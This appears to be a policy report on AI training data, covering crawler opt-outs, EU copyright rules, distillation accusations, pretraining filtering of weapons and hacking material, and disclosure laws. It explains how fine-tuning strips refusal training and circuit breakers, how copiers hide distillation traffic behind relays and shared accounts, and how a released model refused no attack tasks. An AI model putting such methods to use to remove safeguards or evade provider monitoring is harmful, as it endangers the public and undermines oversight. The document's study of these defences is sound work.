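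Cloudflare identifies crawlers with several kinds of evidence. The user agent, the name a crawler gives itself, is the weakest because it can be false. OpenAI and other operators publish the internet addresses their crawlers use, so Cloudflare can check whether a visitor calling itself GPTBot comes from one of OpenAI's addresses. Some crawlers sign their requests with a secret key, which an impostor doesn't have. For visitors that give no name, Cloudflare compares behaviour, such as the speed and order of requests, with patterns across millions of other sites, which a single newspaper couldn't do from its own logs.

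Identifying crawlers by their behaviour can produce mistakes, and a crawler's owner can dispute the result. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that it had set up new websites, banned all crawlers from them, and found that Perplexity's search service could still answer questions about their contents. It said Perplexity had sent crawlers disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's.

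On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare (2025) announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they had permission or paid. Before then, crawlers were let in unless the site owner blocked them. Cloudflare also began testing a system called pay per crawl. When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with a price and the web's rarely used status code 402, "Payment Required". If the crawler repeats the request and agrees to pay, Cloudflare delivers the page, collects the money and passes it to the publisher.

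Cloudflare tightened the default a year later. The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026) says that, starting on 15 September, training crawlers are blocked from any page that carries advertising unless the owner opts in. *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults*, a commentator's account, says the default applies to new domains and also covers bots that fetch a page live to answer a user's question. It adds that Cloudflare now treats a crawler with several purposes according to the strictest rule that applies to any of them. Because Googlebot collects pages for both search and training, an owner who blocks training also blocks Googlebot and may disappear from Google's results.

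Most small sites depend on search traffic from Google. They can ask Google through robots.txt not to train on their pages, but if they enforce the request by blocking Google at the network, they lose that traffic. They can block a developer that has no search engine without this loss.

### A common signal for AI training

The IETF began work nearly two years ago on a standard way to state what AI companies may do with a page. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), in its September 2026 draft, defines three categories of use. "AI training" means using a file to change the learned parameters of a generative model. "AI use" means feeding a file to such a model when the user didn't supply it, as when a chatbot looks up a news story. "Search" means pointing people to the original, and excludes written summaries. An owner can allow each use, disallow it or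 state no preference, and if two statements conflict, the stricter one applies.

IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page shows that the working group had set August 2026 as its target for proposed standards, but the September text still carries a warning that it does not reflect consensus. The group has argued longest over search and live use of pages. Keller and Thomson write that "preferences are not a security mechanism", and even under a finished standard, recipients would decide whether to comply.

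On 30 October 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft acted ahead of the group. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a short proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, that lets a site owner add one rule to robots.txt instead of listing every crawler. The rule names an invented user agent that stands for AI training in general. Anthropic is introducing support now, OpenAI promised it "in the coming months" in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, and Google plans it for 2027. Microsoft will retire its older opt-outs in early 2027, so sites that rely on them will have to switch, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Meta has not committed to supporting the signal.

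The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks that may not matter, because support from the four largest search and AI providers could make it the standard in practice. She also notes that the proposal has no matching signal for search, although Google and Microsoft control almost the whole search market and could have made "search yes, training no" easy to express.

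Publishers object to the draft. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, reads it as permitting training unless a site objects. Paul Bannister of the advertising company Raptive called it "window dressing" because the four companies haven't promised to stop buying material from other scrapers or using public archives. Bannister's objection is more serious, because a company can keep its own crawler away from a site and still train on that site's articles.

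### What European law adds

In the EU, the same request can have legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. Owners can reserve it for online works with a machine-readable notice. The AI Act requires companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

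The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its signatories commit to using crawlers that "read and follow" robots.txt, respecting other widely accepted opt-out formats, and not getting around paywalls. This applies to crawlers that a company runs or has someone run on its behalf. The code has no such commitment for material that third parties scraped on their own account, so only ordinary copyright law applies there, which is close to the gap Bannister complained of. Companies that own a search engine are only "encouraged" to make sure that opting out doesn't hurt a site's place in search results.

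The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) says that the EU's AI Office supervises every provider on this point, including non-signatories, with enforcement powers from August 2026. It also mentions a pending case, C-250/25, in which the Court of Justice will interpret Article 4. Until the court rules, it is uncertain exactly how much a robots.txt file reserves.

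In draft privacy guidelines, the European Data Protection Board tells AI developers to avoid sites that refuse scraping through robots.txt or similar means, according to *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026). This is meant to protect the people whose details appear on a page, who may have no connection with the site's owner.

### How much has closed, and to whom

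Restrictions spread quickly after ChatGPT's release. Between April 2023 and April 2024, robots.txt requests to keep AI crawlers out went from covering almost none of the text in common training datasets to covering more than 5% of it, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites, according to figures repeated in *terms.txt* (2026). Copies made earlier still exist, so a developer that crawled the web in 2022 has a collection that one starting today lacks.

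News sites are much more likely to block AI crawlers than the web as a whole. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. If crawlers obey these blocks, the text still open to them gets worse on average. Developers can make up for the loss by licensing text, if they can afford it.

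Website owners who try to keep their work out of AI training often block web archives too. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has published free copies of the web since 2008, which AI companies and researchers in many fields use. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, reports that 41.3% of surveyed sites block Common Crawl's crawler, more than block any other. Publishers have a sensible reason to do so, since anyone can download the archive and train on it, but blocking also removes their articles from the copy that linguists and historians would use. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, reported in January 2026 that the *Guardian* and the *New York Times* had restricted the Internet Archive for similar reasons.

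Zyte's *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* argues that giving robots.txt legal weight will create accidental monopolies. Zyte sells scraping tools, so it would lose business under such a rule. The argument still has some force because large developers already hold old collections of web data and can afford licences, and because of Google's position in search. Payment per page could help small developers if prices stay low, since they could buy a few thousand pages without negotiating a contract. It would not help an archive that wants to copy everything and has no income from sales.

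### Copying a model through its answers

Developers can also get training data from a model on sale. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model on them. Researchers first did this using the probabilities the stronger model gave to every possible next token. The error is −Σ *q* ln *p*, summed over those tokens, where *q* is the stronger model's probability for a token and *p* is the probability from the model in training. Customers of a commercial model usually see only the text, so the copier treats each token of the answer as correct, and the error becomes −ln *p*, as in ordinary training.

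Training a model on another model's answers can take very little money and computing power. Suppose a company collects 10 billion tokens of answers. At $15 per million, which was the list price for output from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, they cost $150,000. Fine-tuning a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on them once takes about 6 × 37 billion × 10 billion, or 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/1,500 of what V3's main training run used. A limit on chips therefore does little to prevent this fine-tuning, though the copier still needs a capable model to start from.

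Some of the best evidence that the technique works comes from DeepSeek's tests on its own models. Its January 2025 paper on R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, describes fine-tuning smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's answers, solved 47%.

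Distillation is often uncontroversial, since companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, so a customer that does this breaches its contract. Such a breach is hard to pursue against a company in another country that signed up under a false name.

### The advisory of September 2026

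On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling other companies' models on a huge scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says the companies took billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is central to how they develop AI. According to the advisory, they reached the models through cloud companies, resellers and a grey market of relays that hide where a request comes from, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

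Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, highlights the advisory's criticism of DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million. The advisory calls the figure misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek counted only the cost of renting chips for V3, multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed $2 an hour, and its report said plainly that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

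Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, which were released in December 2024 and January 2025. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which weren't released until August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but the claim can't be right for the originals. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so no account check could have stopped Moonshot from using it. These problems don't refute the main accusation. In February, Anthropic had separately attributed about 150,000 exchanges through fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

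Reuters reported in November 2026, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks with the United States in July. DeepSeek gave a more specific defence in material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. It said that it had trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages, some of which happened to contain answers from OpenAI's models. That is plausible because people often post chatbot answers online and crawlers collect them with everything else, though it may not be the full explanation.

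How much of China's progress comes from copying is disputed. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits the public evidence better. DeepSeek's own experiment shows that training on good answers can greatly improve a weaker model, but those answers don't provide the pretrained model or the engineering that let V3 train on restricted chips. Anthropic's counts for DeepSeek and MiniMax also differ almost ninetyfold, with no matching difference in the quality of their models. This evidence isn't conclusive, since Anthropic could count only the traffic it caught on its own service.

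### Watching customers to protect a model

A copier collects a model's answers after that model is deployed but before training the copy. By checking accounts, the company that runs the original model can therefore stop a laboratory it has no other way to reach from building the copy. This works only while the copier is still collecting answers, because nobody can take them back afterwards.

The agencies recommend watching for odd accounts and traffic, such as new customers who immediately use the maximum allowed or subscriptions used far more than one person could manage. They also want model companies, cloud providers and resellers to compare records, because a copier that spreads its requests over ten services may look normal on each. Developers can also give copiers less to learn from. OpenAI, for example, has hidden its reasoning models' full working from customers since 2024.

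Detection errors harm honest customers. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to copiers, and its detector catches 90% of the copiers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It flags 900 copiers and 9,990 innocent customers, so only about one flagged account in twelve belongs to a copier. If the company asks the innocent customers for proof of identity, most lose a little time. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. This is worse for innocent customers, who get a poorer product without knowing it. Safety researchers are especially at risk because they often send thousands of similar prompts from a new account to measure how a model behaves, and secretly altered answers would spoil their results.

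Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. Prompts can contain medical questions, legal problems or unpublished work, and a company looking for suspicious prompts has to examine many innocent ones. Sharing records between companies makes it easier to link one person's activity across services. Companies could do much of the detection using request volumes, timing and payment details, without anyone reading a prompt, and could share records only for accounts they have already investigated. These limits would let some copiers through, particularly patient ones who keep each account's use close to an ordinary customer's.

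## Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer can remove some of its data before training, whether it crawled the data, bought it or copied it from another model. Developers have long removed spam and duplicate pages. Some now also remove texts that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer, so that the model never learns how to do these things and does not need training to withhold that knowledge.

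The usual safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the pretrained model on dangerous requests paired with refusals. This changes the model's answers but leaves most of the knowledge in its weights, so anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again to undo the refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that even safeguards designed to resist such tampering consistently fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (each step is one round of adjustments to the weights). If the model never learned the dangerous knowledge, an attacker has to teach it, which takes suitable data as well as computing power.

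### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance*, a project of the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, used a simple pipeline to filter its training data. Its main dataset held about 410 million web documents, far too many for people to read.

The filter begins with a keyword screen. The researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on subjects close to biological weapons, then dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, leaving 6,178. A program then searched every document for these terms, which costs little because it needs no AI chips. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went into the training set without further screening.

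A classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, scores each remaining document from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be dangerous. The researchers used a very low threshold and removed every document that scored above 0.0105.

A model trained on less text would be worse for reasons unrelated to weapons, so the researchers replaced the removed text by repeating some of what remained or, in one version, adding biology documents that the classifier had cleared. They then trained a new model from random weights. A developer that discovers after training that its filter missed dangerous material has to pay for another training run or rely on other safeguards.

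Every filter misses some dangerous documents and removes some harmless ones. Suppose a collection has a million documents, of which 10,000 are dangerous. The keyword screen flags 98% of the dangerous documents and 7.5% of the harmless ones. The classifier then reads only the flagged documents. On a strict setting, it removes 99% of the dangerous documents it reads and 50% of the harmless ones. On a lenient setting, it removes 95% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones.

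| Filter | Dangerous documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords alone | 200 | 74,250 |
| Keywords, then strict classifier | 298 | 37,125 |
| Keywords, then lenient classifier | 690 | 7,425 |

Compared with keywords alone, the lenient classifier saves 66,825 harmless documents and lets 490 more dangerous ones through. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a model can learn from those 490 documents, which the table doesn't show. The harmless documents still removed are mostly about biology and medicine, because that is where the keywords occur. In the researchers' own tests, the keyword list found 98% of the dangerous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. More than a third of the test documents were dangerous. Dangerous documents are much rarer on the open web, so a much smaller share of the documents flagged there would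 be dangerous.

### What "Deep Ignorance" found

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models that differed only in how their training data was filtered. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. Even the most compute-intensive filter added only 0.83% to the compute of a training run.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on virology, gene editing and similar subjects that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. But always picking the longest answer scores 46%, which makes the raw test a poor measure of knowledge. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second version in which the model is not given the options together. Instead, software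 calculates how probable the model finds each answer separately and selects the most probable.

| Filter | WMDP-Bio, options shown together | WMDP-Bio, options scored separately | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords, with the classifier added in the last stage of pretraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

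The filtered models did about as well as guessing when each answer option was scored separately. They kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance when they could see all the options, though it is hard to tell how much of that lead reflects remaining biology knowledge rather than skill at multiple-choice tests. Filtering hardly changed general ability. The average score on four general tests was 56.05% without filtering and between 55.5% and 57.9% with it, and most of the apparent gain came from one test of predicting the last word of a passage.

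The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the dangerous-biology papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected only by the best methods applied after training. One of those methods is circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' dangerous knowledge.

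The attack took about 17 hours on two chips and used roughly 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much computation, and that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They are more hopeful that attackers will struggle to find good data. Building the WMDP tests and their document collections cost over $200,000, and material for a real weapon would probably be harder to assemble than material for a harmless stand-in.

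Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. Filtered models did well on 1,000 questions drawn from the abstracts of biology papers when they were given the abstracts. A model with a web search tool could therefore look up information that had been filtered out of its training data. Someone who can find the right paper can also read it without a model, which limits the extra danger. But a layperson could answer these questions from the abstract, so the test does not show whether a filtered model could turn a difficult paper into usable instructions. Circuit breaking blocked these open-book answers and combined well with filtering, but every combination failed when fine-tuning and a supplied text were used together.

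The team also tried adding false biology to the training data, on the theory that accurate information would be harder to teach to a model trained on errors than to one that had never seen the material. Adding the false material worked no better than filtering alone.

### Anthropic's experiments and the question of scale

Five days after the press covered *Deep Ignorance*, Anthropic published a similar but broader experiment, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) cut their model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, about three fewer correct answers per hundred, with no significant drop in general knowledge, coding or prose. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the model's lead over random guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model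 already scored near chance, so a larger effect would have been hard to see. They left the effect of later fine-tuning to future work.

Chen and colleagues' most useful finding may be that their best method for detecting dangerous documents failed when they used it to filter training data. They compared six methods on examples that a language model had written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of what to look for, did best. Running it over the whole dataset was too expensive, so they tried adding it as a second step after a smaller classifier. The filter was meant to lower the model's score on the weapons questions, but the model scored slightly higher than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the invented examples. A high score on labelled documents is therefore weak evidence that a filter works. To find out, a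 developer has to train a model on the filtered data, which is expensive.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, reported a much stronger result from filtering single tokens instead of whole documents, so that a long article with one bad paragraph loses only that paragraph. The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. At 1.8 billion weights, the filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The effect grew with model size across a hundredfold range of compute, and performance on related subjects fell little.

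That is encouraging, since a safeguard that weakened with scale would be least effective where it matters most. But applying the result to current models requires a large extrapolation. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a current open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some capabilities but warns that filtering large datasets leads to high costs, errors and lower-quality data. The added computing looks manageable on O'Brien's figures. Expert labels are harder to obtain, particularly for languages other than English, and nearly all the data in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment was in English.

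### Why it matters most for open-weight models

A company that keeps its model's weights private can screen prompts and answers, suspend accounts and withdraw the model. It loses all of these defences when it publishes the weights, even if the hosting site later removes the file. Removing dangerous material from the training data can still protect a published model, because whatever is kept out of the weights stays out until someone makes the effort to add it.

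Filtering is also useful for private models, because screening never catches every bad request. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep the dangerous material in a separate database and connect it only for users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers. This relies on a filtered model's ability to use whatever is in its prompt, which is otherwise a weakness of filtering. It doesn't work with published weights, since the developer can no longer control what people connect to the model.

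OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Outsiders have little evidence beyond such statements. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that the large companies have the resources to filter but are "incredibly secretive", for competitive reasons and out of concern about copyright. Several have mentioned filtering, but when *Deep Ignorance* came out, none had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Public summaries of training data might provide some of this information if they are detailed enough.

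### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot gave more detail than most in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish the weights within two weeks. During development, its engineers noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that they traced this to security-related text in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks that software can score. They removed both, kept ordinary coding tasks, and measured the effect.

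In Moonshot's own test, the model gets a program such as the Linux kernel, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The earlier K3 solved 33.3%, and a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%.

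The two versions had the same training apart from the removal, so the difference between 90.5% and 81% shows the removal's effect. It doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training without cuts had raised the score by 57 points over K3, and the removal reversed only a sixth of that gain. The model Moonshot published was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

The result is weak evidence about pretraining filters, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so it inherited whatever K3 learned in pretraining. Removing security material at that stage mainly avoids adding to that knowledge. Testing the method in *Deep Ignorance* would require a new model of this size trained from random weights on filtered text, and no developer has published one.

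Government testers have since confirmed that the released model is dangerous in absolute terms. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to selected users in June. The two performed about equally on three cyber ranges, which are simulated corporate networks for attack exercises, and neither completed the hardest one. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to modify it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42. The institute had no access to the version without cuts, so it could not measure how much more dangerous that version might have been.

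Moonshot said it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It argued that open models also help organisations inspect old software that gets little attention. Matching a June model is consistent with not extending the frontier. But Anthropic monitors who uses Mythos 5 and blocks dangerous requests, and nobody can do that with Kimi. A developer that promises only to stay behind the leaders will also publish more dangerous models every year, because the leaders' models keep improving.

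China's government may set a firmer limit through export controls it proposed in October, which would ban exporting AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. Anyone in the world can download published weights, so the final wording could matter a good deal to companies like Moonshot.

### Facts are easier to remove than skills

Filtering works best on knowledge that few documents contain and that a model could not easily work out, such as which mutations let a particular virus spread between mammals. It is less suited to stopping a model from finding flaws in software. Finding a flaw requires reading code, noticing where the program handles input unsafely and testing what happens, and programmers need the same skills to repair it. A filter that removed everything useful to an attacker would therefore leave a model that is poor at coding, which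 no developer wants to sell.

A joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, published by NIST, the US standards agency, gave the model 32% on a hacking test built from flaws in the Chrome browser, well behind the leading American models. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation may explain the shortfall. Within months, further training more than doubled the model's score on Moonshot's own hacking test, even with the security material removed.

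Dangerous ability in chemistry and biology also depends partly on reasoning, not only on knowing facts. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, argues that a model trained to reason like a doctoral chemist will understand explosives, because the same competence covers both. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that passed every filter. One reason to think they can is that language models sometimes infer a fact that no single training document states. The medical experiment does not settle this, because it measured how well small models predicted medical text. A large model that reasons for an hour before answering might work out much of what it had never read.

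Behaviour is even harder to remove. Two research teams that filtered out toxic text found that their models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to trick into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no precise information to be rude or to go along with a bad request, so it can still do both when examples are removed from its training data. Filtering may even make the model less able to recognise toxic text.

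### Restricting the data itself

If an attacker's main obstacle is finding data to fine-tune on, a government could try to keep that data scarce. This would be part of what *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) calls frontier data governance, meaning policies that monitor and control data throughout AI development to reduce the risks of the most capable models. Most data law protects the people whose details or writing the data contains, while frontier data governance addresses what a model could do after learning from it.

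One set of recommendations would make filtering compulsory and require developers above some threshold to show their datasets to an outside evaluator. Companies that sell data would have to verify who is buying certain datasets and tell the government, much as proposed American rules would have required cloud providers to identify their customers. Datasets, and the programs that generate artificial ones, would need better security. Owners of dangerous files could plant canary tokens in them, which are strings that appear nowhere else. A model that can complete such a string was almost certainly trained on the file.

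Data is harder to control than chips because it is easy to copy. Hausenloy and colleagues also worry about synthetic data from models outside the rules. An attacker could use distillation to undo filtering, by training the filtered model on material generated by an unfiltered one.

Biology offers the clearest test of whether access controls would help. When the Arc Institute trained its Evo 2 model on DNA sequences, it left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. It released the model with open weights in 2025. In November that year, James Black and colleagues reported fine-tuning it on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not been trained on, and could weakly identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity, although the added data included no sequences from that virus. The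 missing data was easy to find because researchers around the world use public databases of viral genomes.

In early 2026 a group of researchers proposed in *Science* that governments sort biological data into security levels, similar to laboratory safety levels. Nearly all of it would stay open. The tightest controls would cover new results that link changes in a dangerous virus to traits such as how easily it spreads. Approved researchers would work with those results in secure computing environments. The proposal sensibly focuses on unpublished data, because there is no practical way to recall a genome that thousands of laboratories have already downloaded.

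In late 2011 an American advisory board tried to withhold such results, asking *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of two papers on making bird flu spread between ferrets. No working system existed for passing the details to the scientists who needed them, some of whom were tracking the same mutations in wild birds. The board reversed itself within months, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. A system of security levels would need a quick process for deciding who gets access, and that process would have to cover researchers in poorer countries where outbreaks often begin.

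Filters create a small version of the same problem, because a good one searches hundreds of millions of documents and sets aside the material an attacker would want for fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but did not release the documents they had removed.

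## Training-data disclosure and orders to delete models

Developers that filter their training data voluntarily also decide how much to say about it. The EU and California now require developers to publish a description of the data they trained on. American regulators have gone further in a few cases, ordering companies to destroy models built from data the companies had no right to use. Both measures concern decisions made before training, but developers must disclose their data only once a model is released to the public, and deletion orders usually come even later.

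### The EU's public summary

The AI Act requires every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including open-weight developers, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form. The summary covers data from every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, but not documents that a finished model only looks up. Developers must publish it by the day the model goes on the market.

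The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The table sets the form's fields beside the answers in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

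| Field | What the developer must give | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and model | Names, contacts, any model it was built from, date of EU release | Not built from an earlier model; 3 September 2026 |
| Size and type | One of three size bands each for text, images, audio and video; kinds of content; languages; latest collection date | Top band for all four; some data as late as 6 August 2026 |
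| Public datasets | Name and link for each one above 3% of the public data of its type; a general description of the rest | Common Crawl, with no link or version |
| Private datasets | Whether rightsholders licensed any; names of other private datasets only if publicly known | "Other" on licences, instead of yes or no; other private data used, none named |
| Crawled data | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | GPTBot; March 2013 to May 2026; kinds of site but no domains |
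| User data | Whether the company trained on prompts or data from its other services | No for the model itself; yes for products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| Synthetic data | Names of marketed models that generated it; information about any others | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed internal and third-party models |
| Other sources | A description, for example of data people wrote or labelled | Work by experienced professionals, among others |
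| Copyright opt-outs | Whether it signed the code of practice; how it respects opt-outs | Signed; GPTBot is designed to obey robots.txt |
| Illegal content | A general description of how it avoids or removes it | Measures that "may include" filters and classifiers |

The size bands are too wide to reveal much. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range, and the top band has no ceiling, so DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would fall in the same band as a dataset ten times as large. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, found that the questions about sources distinguish developers better than the bands do. Open Future, a think tank whose proposals shaped the form, had proposed requiring exact sizes and complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office had weakened the proposal.

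The list of domains could be much more useful, because publishers could look themselves up. A large developer must list the 10% of domains that supplied the most material, which would be 2 million domains if its crawler collected from 20 million. Smaller companies must list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. An illustrator with a small portfolio site would probably not appear. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell owners of unlisted sites on request whether they scraped them, and the AI Office will not check for individual works.

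The form also does not show whether a developer removed material on biological weapons. Its field on illegal content covers material such as terrorist content and child sexual abuse images, but most of the papers that a biology filter removes are legal. The Commission also expressly excludes data selection practices, such as choosing data to make a model more capable. A developer could therefore complete every field without mentioning the filter.

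### What researchers found in the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turned the form into 242 checks. An evaluator scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, weighted the scores by importance, and combined them into grades for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether an affected person can find it and act on it). A second person verified the scores.

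By January 2026, graders had found only five documents to assess, and none came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33.3% and 24.5%, though Microsoft had not labelled its document as the required summary. When asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft answered that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

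These grades measure how well a company filled in the form. The researchers had no access to the training data, so they could not check whether the answers were true. The image company Bria earned an A for usefulness partly because it reported using only licensed data, and the form requires very little information about licensed data.

The large developers published their training-data summaries as enforcement approached. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, put the typical grade at C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No developer had named the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl but didn't say which version they used, and each version contains different pages.

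The group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to cover 80 summaries and lists 46 more models that appear to need one. No graded model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta scores above C+ on either measure. The best grades go mainly to smaller developers, such as Pleias in France. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent model developers its first formal requests on 24 August. The most useful field on the form is the list of domains, but it will have little effect if the Office accepts categories of website instead.

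### California's AB 2013 and the trade-secret objection

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must post a summary of a generative AI system's training data before they make the system available to Californians, and the law also covers systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the summary's twelve topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. The law sets no penalty, so the state would probably sue under its general law on unfair competition.

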